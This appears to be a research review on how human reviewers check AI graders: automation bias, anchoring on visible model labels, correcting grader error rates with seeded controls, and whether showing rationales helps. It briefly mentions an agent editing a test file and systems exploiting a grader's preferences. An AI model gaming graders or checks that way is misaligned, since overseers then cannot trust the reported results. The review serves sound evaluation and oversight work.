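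Manzey and colleagues measured how long participants spent on each reading. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted it. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people continued their checking routine but no longer paid attention to what it showed them. They thought discounting was unlikely because the participants were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. However, someone who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it might also have kept to the usual pace, and the researchers acknowledged that the result was not conclusive.

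Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 participants had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the person had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they saw. Three of these four reported that the flow of nitrogen was normal, when it had been far below normal. The remaining person recalled the contradictory readings correctly but had accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings they had checked.

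| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened everything needed | Had opened everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 people | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 18 of 42 people | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 people | 6 | 5 |

Early stopping therefore explains many of the errors in these experiments. Most of the rest also seem to involve inattention, and only one person clearly knew about the contrary evidence and overrode it.

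A weakness of the recall test is that people took it after making their decision. Someone who saw the low nitrogen flow, dismissed it and then remembered it as normal would count as inattentive, even though they had discounted the evidence. Someone who expected a normal reading might also have misread a low one, which would be closer to confirmation bias. With only four such cases, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

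The effect of an earlier failure is further evidence that attention matters. Of the 44 participants who had encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, only 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. Among the participants who worked with the aid for longest, Reichenbach and colleagues found that an early failure made people trust the aid less, and their trust took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. They still checked thoroughly after that, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among people who had not seen the aid fail. Asking reviewers how much they trust a grader may therefore be a poor way to find out how carefully they check it.

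Reviewing software can record clicks in the same way. The record will show whether a reviewer opened the transcript before confirming a verdict, but not whether they took in what it contained. Timing may be more informative, since people who notice a contradiction tend to slow down. A reviewer who spends no longer on seeded errors than on ordinary items is probably not noticing them.

### Twenty minutes of research after seeing the answer

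The Berlin participants had to remember which readings to open, but their training told them what the readings meant. People who check a grader often have to find the evidence and work out whether it contradicts the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a task of this kind in *Confirmation bias*. The first experiment, in which some people saw arguments for both answers, produced no overall gain in accuracy. For the second, they recruited 106 freelancers, gave them more time and let them use the web.

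Each participant answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and set the slider again. After about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

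Half of the participants also received six research questions for each item, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Both groups did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer from the model, even though the recommended research added up to about 16 hours per person. On average, participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they first read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong.

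The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. The 67 participants in the first wave received a fixed payment per question. The 39 in the second wave also earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could spend more than 20 minutes on a question. The second-wave participants still became more confident in wrong answers after research. This makes lack of effort a less likely explanation, although few of them used the extra time. The researchers also changed other instructions between the waves, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

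The AI-written research questions may even have done some harm. In the first wave, participants who received them were slightly less accurate, at 72% compared with 74%. Across both waves, the questions made people less confident in the model's right answers but not in its wrong ones. A later version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible reason. Experts assessed the research questions for the twelve items that the model had got wrong. The same model had written both the answers and the questions. The experts thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

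Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have become more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. This is a plausible mistake, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, an answer about the law of evidence might describe a rule correctly but apply it to a case the rule does not cover. Someone who looks up the rule will confirm that the description is accurate but learn very little about whether the conclusion is right.

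The participants' written comments suggest another explanation. Many had become more confident because they found no evidence against the answer. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and added that they could have put the probability at 100%.

Becoming more confident after such a search can be reasonable. The model was right 75% of the time, so the odds before any research were 3:1. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching would reveal a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and for none of the right ones. If the search finds no contradiction, the odds rise to 5:1, or 83%. This increase in confidence is correct even if the answer later proves to be wrong, but it does not justify near-certainty. Confidence of 99% would require a search that exposes about 97% of wrong answers, far more than a layperson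 could expect from 20 minutes of reading about surgery.

This defense can justify higher confidence in individual wrong answers, but not higher average confidence across them. In the same example, participants would find a contradiction for 40% of the wrong answers and their confidence in those would fall to zero, while their confidence in the other 60% would rise to 83%. Their average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 50%. In general, if people correctly judge how informative their evidence is, research cannot be expected to raise their average confidence in wrong answers. In this experiment it did, so the participants probably gave too much weight to what they found or to finding nothing.

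Confirmation bias would cause this mistake, but so would the difficulty of the questions. A person who doesn't know the law of evidence can read a page that refutes the answer without realizing that it does. If they don't know how likely this is, they will treat an unsuccessful search for contrary evidence as stronger support for the answer than it is. They would make the same mistake with an answer from any source they had reason to believe, including a textbook.

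The web may also have been misleading. Language models learn largely from text on the web, so the questions that GPT-4 got wrong may often be ones for which the pages that are easiest to find suggest the wrong answer. Participants could then have weighed what they found fairly and still become more confident in a mistake. The experiment included only twelve wrong answers, so a few such questions could have had a large effect on the average.

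Participants' odds that the model's answer was correct rose by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong, so they could distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent. This counts against an extreme form of confirmation bias in which evidence has no influence.

The researchers also recruited ten people who answered the questions by searching the web without seeing any AI answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as that of the people who saw the model's answers, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 other participants, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The people who saw the model's answers mostly scored close to 75%, the model's own score. It looks as though the answers helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, which the difficulty of the questions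 would not explain. However, the group of ten was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. A more direct test would compare how people with and without the model's answers did on the twelve questions the model got wrong. If the web was misleading on those questions, the people working alone should have made the same mistakes.

Confirmation bias is therefore a likely cause of the rise in confidence, but the experiment does not show how much of the rise it explains. Participants saw the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so some of the rise may come from the reasoning.

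The participants did look for evidence, so the simplest form of early stopping can't explain these results. They may still have stopped too soon, by checking the claims in the model's answer but not looking for reasons to prefer the other answer. A reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that every quotation in an answer is accurate and then accepting the grader's pass without asking whether the quotations support the conclusion.

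## How much do visible verdicts change the reported results?

Showing reviewers the grader's verdicts may change both the published result for the system under test and the published accuracy of the grader. Evaluators calculate the system's result from the labels that remain after review, and they often measure the grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's labels. If people saw the verdicts while choosing those labels, this validation is circular, because it partly compares the grader with itself.

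### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large the effect on both figures can be. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods and paid 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five annotators read each quote and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

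One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen for the same quote. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted on the answer form. All three groups could ignore the suggestions.

Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. When a label needed four votes out of five, the figure rose from 24% to between 56% and 65%. Unanimous agreement also became more common.

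Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 as if it were a grader being validated, using F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model also applied). Suppose a model applies a label to 30 quotes, people apply it to 20, and 10 quotes are on both lists. Precision is 10/30 and recall is 10/20. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two list lengths, or 20/50 = .40. If people who have seen the model's labels instead choose 30 quotes, 24 of which match, F1 rises to 48/60 = .80, even though the model's labels are the same.

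The real figures were close to those in this example. GPT-4's average F1 was .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, using labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

| Model and label | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with the model's suggestions |
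|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average of all labels | .47 | .79 |
| Llama, average of all labels | .44 | .79 |
| GPT-4, "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" | .28 | .82 |
| GPT-4, "Unmet community needs" | .45 | .55 |
| GPT-4, "Discussion of post-pandemic future" | .81 | .81 |

An increase of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose a team required an F1 of at least .75 before letting GPT-4 apply a label without human review. The team would approve 1 of the 20 labels if it scored GPT-4 against annotations people made unaided, but 16 if it used annotations people made with GPT-4's suggestions in view.

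The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the speakers. Without them, a majority of annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination. When annotators could see GPT-4's list, a majority found it in 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's, compared with 54 seconds without any. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewing is slower in itself. The extra question may also have drawn attention to the suggestions and made annotators more likely to adopt them. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as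 often as those without.

### Were the changed labels worse?

The experiment cannot show that the suggestions caused errors, because the task was subjective and had no answer key. Even without suggestions, agreement among annotators was only low to moderate. Annotators could also easily overlook one label in a list of 20, so some suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would have endorsed on reflection.

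The models seem to have interpreted some labels differently from people. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was .62, so the two models were closer to each other than either was to the unaided majority. People who adopted the suggestions may also have adopted the models' interpretation of labels such as "Health Education & Support", which could be better or worse than their own. If the unaided annotators were careless, GPT-4's score of .47 against their labels understates how good it is. But .79 is not a sound estimate either, because the people who supplied the labels for that comparison had seen GPT-4's answers.

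To find out which labels are better, a third person has to compare them without knowing where they came from. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran this test on an older kind of automatic labeling in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five MIT students with months of practice in marking up grammar annotated 360 sentences, recording each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of dependency. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second corrected the result, and two others corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that do the same job. The students did not know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's.

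This produced three sets of corrected labels. Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each set, measuring the share of words where the parser got both the dependency and its type right.

| Starting point for the corrected labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well when the labels started from a person's work. A team that corrected Turbo's output would have reported that Turbo was better by more than four points, and a team that corrected RBG's would have reported the reverse. Each parser gained two to three points even when people had corrected the other parser's output, presumably because the two make some of the same mistakes. An evaluator who validates one grader against human corrections of a different grader's verdicts should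 therefore still expect an error in the grader's favor, though a smaller one.

For each sentence, the student who had not worked on it then judged the competing labels without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the label that started from a person's work in 57% to 64% of disagreements. This rose to 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, the judges split much more evenly. The reviewers had evidently approved real errors, especially errors that only one parser had made.

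Grammar has written guidelines, so "error" has a clearer meaning here than in the conversations about vaccines. However, the human-based labels also came from a reviewer who was looking at someone else's answer. The experiment therefore compares starting from a person's answer with starting from a program's, and may understate the difference between seeing an answer and seeing none.

### Professional assessors of search results and citations

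The works Dietz and colleagues cite for the rubber-stamp effect are mostly about people who take advice from AI, for instance on ethical decisions, rather than people who grade its output. More direct evidence comes from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which employs experienced assessors, runs this evaluation of search systems every year.

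*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of grading how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. For 27 queries, assessors worked without help. For another 29, a GPT-4o-based tool called UMBRELA first removed the passages it considered irrelevant, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For a further 30, UMBRELA filtered passages in the same way, but assessors saw its grades and could change them. The last two procedures differ only in whether assessors saw the grades, but they were used on different queries.

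Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 77 sets of search results by the human grades and again by UMBRELA's, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On individual queries, τ averaged .55 when assessors worked without help, .62 when UMBRELA only filtered the passages, and .72 when its grades were visible. These values correspond to agreement on roughly 78%, 81% and 86% of pairs. Each group had about 30 queries, so differences between the queries could explain part of the increase.

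The difference disappeared when scores were averaged over all the queries, with τ at .89, .89 and .87. Many disagreements on single queries cancel out, and a grader that is equally generous to every system does not change their ranking. It can still inflate a claim such as "the system answered 80% of questions correctly".

Rankings lose some of this protection when a system exploits the grader's preferences. Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best sets of results from the same TREC evaluation and used UMBRELA to reorder each of them. The share of system pairs ranked differently by UMBRELA's grades and by independent human grades rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above .95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades but only .68 to .72 on the human ones. If the assessors had started from UMBRELA's grades instead of grading independently, they would probably have found a smaller gap.

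In another part of the same TREC evaluation, described in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors judged whether the source cited for a sentence in an AI-written answer supported it fully, partially or not at all. They gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch, and in 72% when they could see its label.

The two groups of labels again came from different topics, 22 for the first and 14 for the second. The second group contained fewer sentences that GPT-4o had labeled "partial support", the label assessors disputed most. But the published counts suggest that this difference accounts for only one or two of the 16 points. Most of the increase came from higher agreement within each label. Assessors who could not see GPT-4o's "partial support" labels agreed with them 33% of the time, and those who could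 see them agreed 59% of the time. Agreement rose by 8 to 10 points for each of the other two labels.

Assessors still rejected GPT-4o's most obvious mistakes when they could see its labels. Cases that GPT-4o labeled "full support" and the assessor labeled "no support" made up 5.9% of the total without visible labels and 6.3% with them. The visible labels apparently had the most influence where the right answer was debatable.

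Some of the additional agreement may have made the labels more accurate. Thakur and colleagues had another person label, from scratch, 537 cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. Among the cases from assessors who had worked without GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. An assessor who misses such text and then sees GPT-4o's "full support" label might reread the passage and correct their own label.

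However, this test covers only disagreements, so it leaves out every case in which an assessor accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o. Measuring these commission errors would have required the independent judge to also label a sample of cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed.

### Checks that found little effect

Two small checks suggest that hiding the verdict sometimes makes little difference. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators reviewed a language model's answers to 24 yes-or-no questions about the emotion and tone of each of 40 Polish texts, such as whether the text was ironic or sad. When the annotators could see the model's answers, they agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labeled texts without seeing the answers, agreement fell "only slightly" and the work took about 50% longer. Langner and colleagues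 therefore kept the answers visible for another 160 texts.

The result suggests that visible labels don't always cause a change like the one from .47 to .79. If people and a model mostly agree to begin with, the model can influence few of their labels. GPT-4's suggestions about vaccine conversations could change many more, because unaided majorities had rejected most of them.

The check is weak evidence that the annotators were not influenced. It involved two people, and Langner and colleagues do not report the size of the decrease. The annotators had reviewed the model's answers before they worked without them, so they could have learned how it used labels they had no written definitions for. Many of the 24 labels also apply to few texts, and two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will often agree. The time saving is ambiguous too, because people who check less carefully also finish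 sooner.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a similar check on a more factual task. The study measured how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that do not exist in a given catalog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded whether each recommended title matched a catalog entry. To test the grader, a person labeled 201 titles on a form that showed its verdicts. When the person relabeled 59 of the titles without seeing the verdicts, 56 of the labels (94.9%) stayed the same.

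Ravikumar does not conclude that the verdict had no influence. The second form also offered some different catalog entries, and all three changed labels involved those entries, so the check cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The check was also so small that it would have missed a ten-point effect about two times in three.

An earlier round of the same study had a flaw that hiding the verdict would not have fixed. The form listed only catalog entries found by the text-matching program being tested, so if the program missed the right entry, the person labeling never saw it. The program's measured recall was therefore exactly 100% on the catalog where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded the labels and used a separate search to choose the entries. The same problem can arise when a grader selects which passages of a transcript the reviewer reads.

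People accept wrong answers even when the task is factual. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide emission figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong figures if rejecting one meant having to supply the correct figure. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The proportion of wrong verdicts that reviewers catch therefore depends on who they are and what the software asks them to do, so an evaluator cannot take that proportion from someone else's study.

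### From the override rate to the grader's accuracy

Many evaluators have only the reviewed labels and the number of verdicts the reviewer changed. That number depends on three rates. The grader's error rate, e, is the share of its verdicts that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer reverses. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer reverses.

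Take again the grader that gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, so that e is .10. If d is .50 and f is .02, the reviewer reverses 50 of the wrong verdicts and 18 of the 900 right ones. The override rate, D, is the share of all verdicts that the reviewer reverses:

D = ed + (1 − e)f = (.10 × .50) + (.90 × .02) = .068

The reviewer left 93.2% of the verdicts unchanged, so the evaluator can report 93.2% agreement between grader and reviewer, although the grader is right only 90% of the time. Agreement overstates accuracy whenever the wrong verdicts the reviewer misses outnumber the right ones they reverse. Here, out of 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer missed 50 wrong ones and reversed 18 right ones, so agreement is 32 verdicts, or 3.2 points, higher than accuracy.

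Researchers publish agreement rates of this kind. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) presents a collection of sentences with grammatical labels and reports agreement as the share of labels that an editor left unchanged. Agreement was 97% to 99% in the first round of editing and above 99% in the second. The editors were correcting labels made by other people, but agreement with an AI grader would be calculated the same way.

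The same agreement rate is compatible with very different graders. In the table below, the reviewer always reverses 2% of the right verdicts.

| Grader's accuracy | Wrong verdicts the reviewer reverses | Reported agreement | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 82% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 80% | 26% | 93.2% | 83.6% |

In the middle row, agreement equals the accuracy after review only because the reviewer catches exactly half of the wrong verdicts. An evaluator who sees only the 93.2% cannot tell which row applies.

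Two kinds of control item can provide the missing information: seeded errors, and items whose verdicts are known to be correct. If the reviewer reverses 50 of 100 seeded errors, d is about .50. If they reverse 2 of 100 known-correct verdicts, f is about .02. The evaluator calculates D from the ordinary items only, and rearranges the formula to find e:

e = (D − f) / (d − f) = (.068 − .02) / (.50 − .02) = .10

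This recovers the grader's true error rate and the number of wrong verdicts still in the results. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the grader's wrong verdicts, which leaves 50 errors in every 1,000 verdicts.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Here, the reviewer is the test and a wrong verdict is the condition. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to a different problem, correcting the score of the system under test. They treat the grader as the imperfect test and use a set of human labels to learn how often it passes bad answers and fails good ones. Their method assumes that the human labels are true. If people made those labels while looking at the grader's verdicts, the grader will seem more accurate than it is, and the correction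 will usually be too small.

### How precise is the correction?

The estimate of e depends on several other estimates, so it can be quite uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which in the notation used here is:

Var(e) = [D(1 − D)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/c + e² d(1 − d)/s] / (d − f)²

In this formula, n is the number of ordinary verdicts, c the number of known-correct controls and s the number of seeded errors. With 1,000 ordinary verdicts and 100 controls of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's error rate is about 4% to 16%. Adding 200 more seeded errors hardly changes the interval, while adding 200 known-correct items instead narrows it to between 5% and 15%. Most verdicts are right, so a small mistake in estimating how often the reviewer reverses right verdicts affects the result more than a larger mistake in estimating how often they catch wrong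 ones.

The interval becomes much wider if the reviewer catches few errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when its denominator, here d − f, is small. If a reviewer reverses 10% of wrong verdicts and 2% of right ones, the denominator is only .08. With the original 100 controls of each kind, the interval would then run from zero to more than 40%. If a reviewer accepts everything, d and f are both zero and the formula gives no answer, but the controls would still show that the review was not catching errors.

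Small numbers of controls can also produce impossible results. When Ravikumar used the correction to adjust rates of nonexistent film recommendations, the human labels included only three titles that were really missing from the catalog. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

An evaluator should compare this method with a simpler one, which is to rate a random sample blind. If experts rated 200 ordinary items accurately and the grader was wrong on 10% of them, the interval would be about 6% to 14%. That is narrower than the interval from 200 controls split evenly between the two kinds, and blind rating requires no assumptions about how reviewers respond to controls. A team can reuse controls in later evaluations, though, and use them to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. But reusing the old values of d and f would be risky, since a different reviewer, interface or type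 of question could change both.

### When seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones

The correction assumes that the evaluator knows the right verdict for every control and that the reviewer treats controls like ordinary items. Detection will vary between short answers and long transcripts, so the controls need roughly the same mix of items as the grader's own right and wrong verdicts. The evaluator also has to keep the controls in the queue throughout the review. If reviewers check more carefully because they know about seeded errors, values of d and f measured while the controls are present will not apply to work they do after the controls are removed.

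The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers catch seeded and real errors equally often. Suppose the reviewer still catches 50% of real errors but 80% of seeded ones. The override rate on ordinary items is still .068, so the formula gives:

e = (.068 − .02) / (.80 − .02) = .062

The evaluator would report that the grader is wrong 6.2% of the time instead of 10%. The evaluator would also calculate that the reviewer missed 20% of those errors, or about 12 in every 1,000 verdicts, when the true number is 50.

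| Seeded errors the reviewer reverses | Estimated error rate of the grader | Estimated wrong verdicts missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.1% | 120 |
| 50% (same as real errors) | 10.0% | 50 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12 |
| 95% | 5.2% | 3 |

Flipping verdicts at random, as Dietz and colleagues propose, is likely to produce seeded errors that are too easy to catch. A random flip often produces an absurd verdict, such as a fail for a plainly correct answer. A capable grader's real mistakes tend to involve harder items, where the reviewer may also be unsure. The TREC assessors still rejected GPT-4o's "full support" when they saw no support, but were much more willing to accept a visible "partial support". Seeded errors that changed "no support" to "full support" would have tested them on the kind of mistake they were best at catching.

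Real mistakes by the grader make better controls. But if a team collects mistakes that earlier reviewers caught with the verdict in view, it will again have errors that reviewers tend to catch. It would do better to have experts rate a random sample of items without seeing the grader's verdicts, examine every disagreement, and use the verdicts that prove to be wrong as controls.

A team that has only artificial errors and suspects they are too easy can still use the result as a lower limit. Apart from sampling error, an estimate of 6.2% then means the grader is wrong at least 6.2% of the time.

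## Does showing the grader's reasoning help?

The information shown beside a verdict affects what share of wrong verdicts reviewers catch, so evaluators have to decide whether to include the grader's reasoning. The experiment by Recchia and colleagues cannot show whether the reasoning helps, because participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning together.

### The case for and against rationales

Suppose a grader reports that an agent cheated, and the transcript has 300 messages. Without a rationale, the reviewer may have to read all of them. If the grader explains that the agent edited the test file in message 212, the reviewer can open that message and quickly check whether this is true.

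A wrong verdict can also come with a convincing rationale. Suppose the grader is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer finds its rationale convincing for 90% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. Before the reviewer reads the rationale, the odds that the verdict is right are 9:1. A convincing rationale multiplies those odds by 90/80, which raises the probability from 90% to only 91%. A reviewer who becomes almost certain after reading it has given it far too much weight. The value of a rationale depends on how much harder it is to write a convincing one for a wrong verdict than for a right one, and language models can argue fluently for either.

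Earlier experiments on AI advice gave some support to both views. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong. In a 2023 paper on fact-checking, Chenglei Si and colleagues reported that language models help people verify claims except when the models are convincingly wrong. Passages retrieved from the web did not cause the same over-reliance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, argued in 2023 that people often over-rely on AI because checking takes effort, and that explanations can reduce this over-reliance. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques of other models' work, outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than it did alone.

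In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) drew on this work for an experiment at Google DeepMind that showed different people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output.

### Ten groups and one fact-checker

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

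The researchers also trained a model to do the same job. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. They ran the model 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual online workers who did their own research without the model were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The results below are for those 280 sentences.

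The main experiment had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help from the model. One saw only the model's web searches and their results, and another saw the search results with the quotations the model had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the verdict, the confidence score, and the quotations with the model's reasoning about them. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The researchers warned everyone who received help that the information could be misleading.

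| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of about 45% is what the other two figures in that row imply.)

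Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict helped them most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. On the sentences the model got wrong, they did worse than chance. Showing only search results and quotations helped less when the model was right but did no harm when it was wrong.

The previous section's d − f (the share of wrong verdicts people reject minus the share of right verdicts they reject) measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones. It was 33 points for people without help, 43 for people who saw quotations, and about 31 for people who also saw the reasoning and the verdict. The full display made people accept many more verdicts, both right and wrong, but did not make them better at telling the two apart.

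The verdict accounts for part of this effect. People who saw only the verdict became more accurate when the model was right. They seemed to become less accurate when it was wrong, but that decrease was not statistically significant. The decrease was significant for people who also saw the confidence score, even though the score was never above 62% for these sentences and should have made them cautious. The regression results imply that this group was right about 53% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with about 46% for people who also saw the quotations and reasoning. The reasoning thus appears to have added to the harm, but this is less certain than the harm from the full display, because Jain and colleagues tested for over-reliance by comparing each display with no help, not with the verdict alone.

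The other two displays made little difference. People who saw only search results were right 68.7% of the time. Those who saw opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time, and their accuracy neither rose when the model was right nor fell when it was wrong. They had at least twice as much to read as any other group, and may have ignored much of it.

Quotations may have worked better than reasoning because they did not depend on the model's conclusion. A program checked that each one came word for word from a search result, so a quotation could be accurate even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. People who saw only quotations also had to reach their own conclusion.

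Paying for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. The researchers repeated three of the conditions and offered people a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their answers were right. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the model got wrong. On those sentences, people who saw the reasoning and the verdict were still significantly less accurate than unaided people offered the same bonus. People also took longer with every display than without help.

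The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that the full display harms. Among nine comparisons with unaided people, only the one for quotations showed a significant improvement in overall accuracy (p = .023), and it would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which requires p below about .006. The over-reliance on the full display would pass (p < .001).

### If the model were seldom wrong

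The model was wrong about roughly 40% of these sentences, whereas evaluators normally choose graders that make far fewer mistakes. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 70% without help, 78% with quotations and 82% with the full display. The full display would do better than quotations once the model's accuracy passed about 74%. The DeepMind results give this prediction some support, because some of the other displays did better than quotations on sentences where the model was more confident.

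Having a good grader is not reason enough for a team to show its rationales. Accepting every verdict from such a grader would give 90% accuracy, better than any of the three groups, so the reason to involve people is to find the wrong verdicts. Out of 100 wrong verdicts, people would reject 64 with quotations and about 45 with the full display. They would also reject many right ones, 186 out of 900 with quotations and 126 with the full display, so neither group should have the final say on a verdict.

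These rates come from difficult sentences. On easier ones, people would presumably reject fewer right verdicts, but they might also catch fewer wrong ones. When a model is wrong 40% of the time, people checking it have many chances to notice that it makes mistakes. In the monitoring experiments of the 1990s, people caught far fewer failures when the computer performed steadily, so over-reliance on a grader that rarely errs could be worse than the DeepMind figures suggest.

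### Sending people only the uncertain items

Another option is to have people judge only the cases where the grader is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 of 1,918 sentences (about 15%). This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% when people worked without help, and to 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations.

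The quotations may not have caused the extra two points. The unaided labels came from the first wave of the study. The labels made with quotations came from a later wave that was open to earlier participants, who may have become better at the task.

A final wave makes this more likely. By then, people without help were right about the 280 sentences 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display with the confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. In the combined scheme, accuracy was 90.3% with no help, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full display. Professional reviewers probably resemble these practiced raters more than the beginners in the first wave, so they have less to gain from the model's help, and a wrong verdict can still mislead them.

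Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested the scheme on, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new material.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. The published figures imply that the model gave about 236 wrong verdicts, about 111 of them on the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 went into the results without review. They make up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best version of the scheme, and better review of the uncertain sentences could not have removed them.

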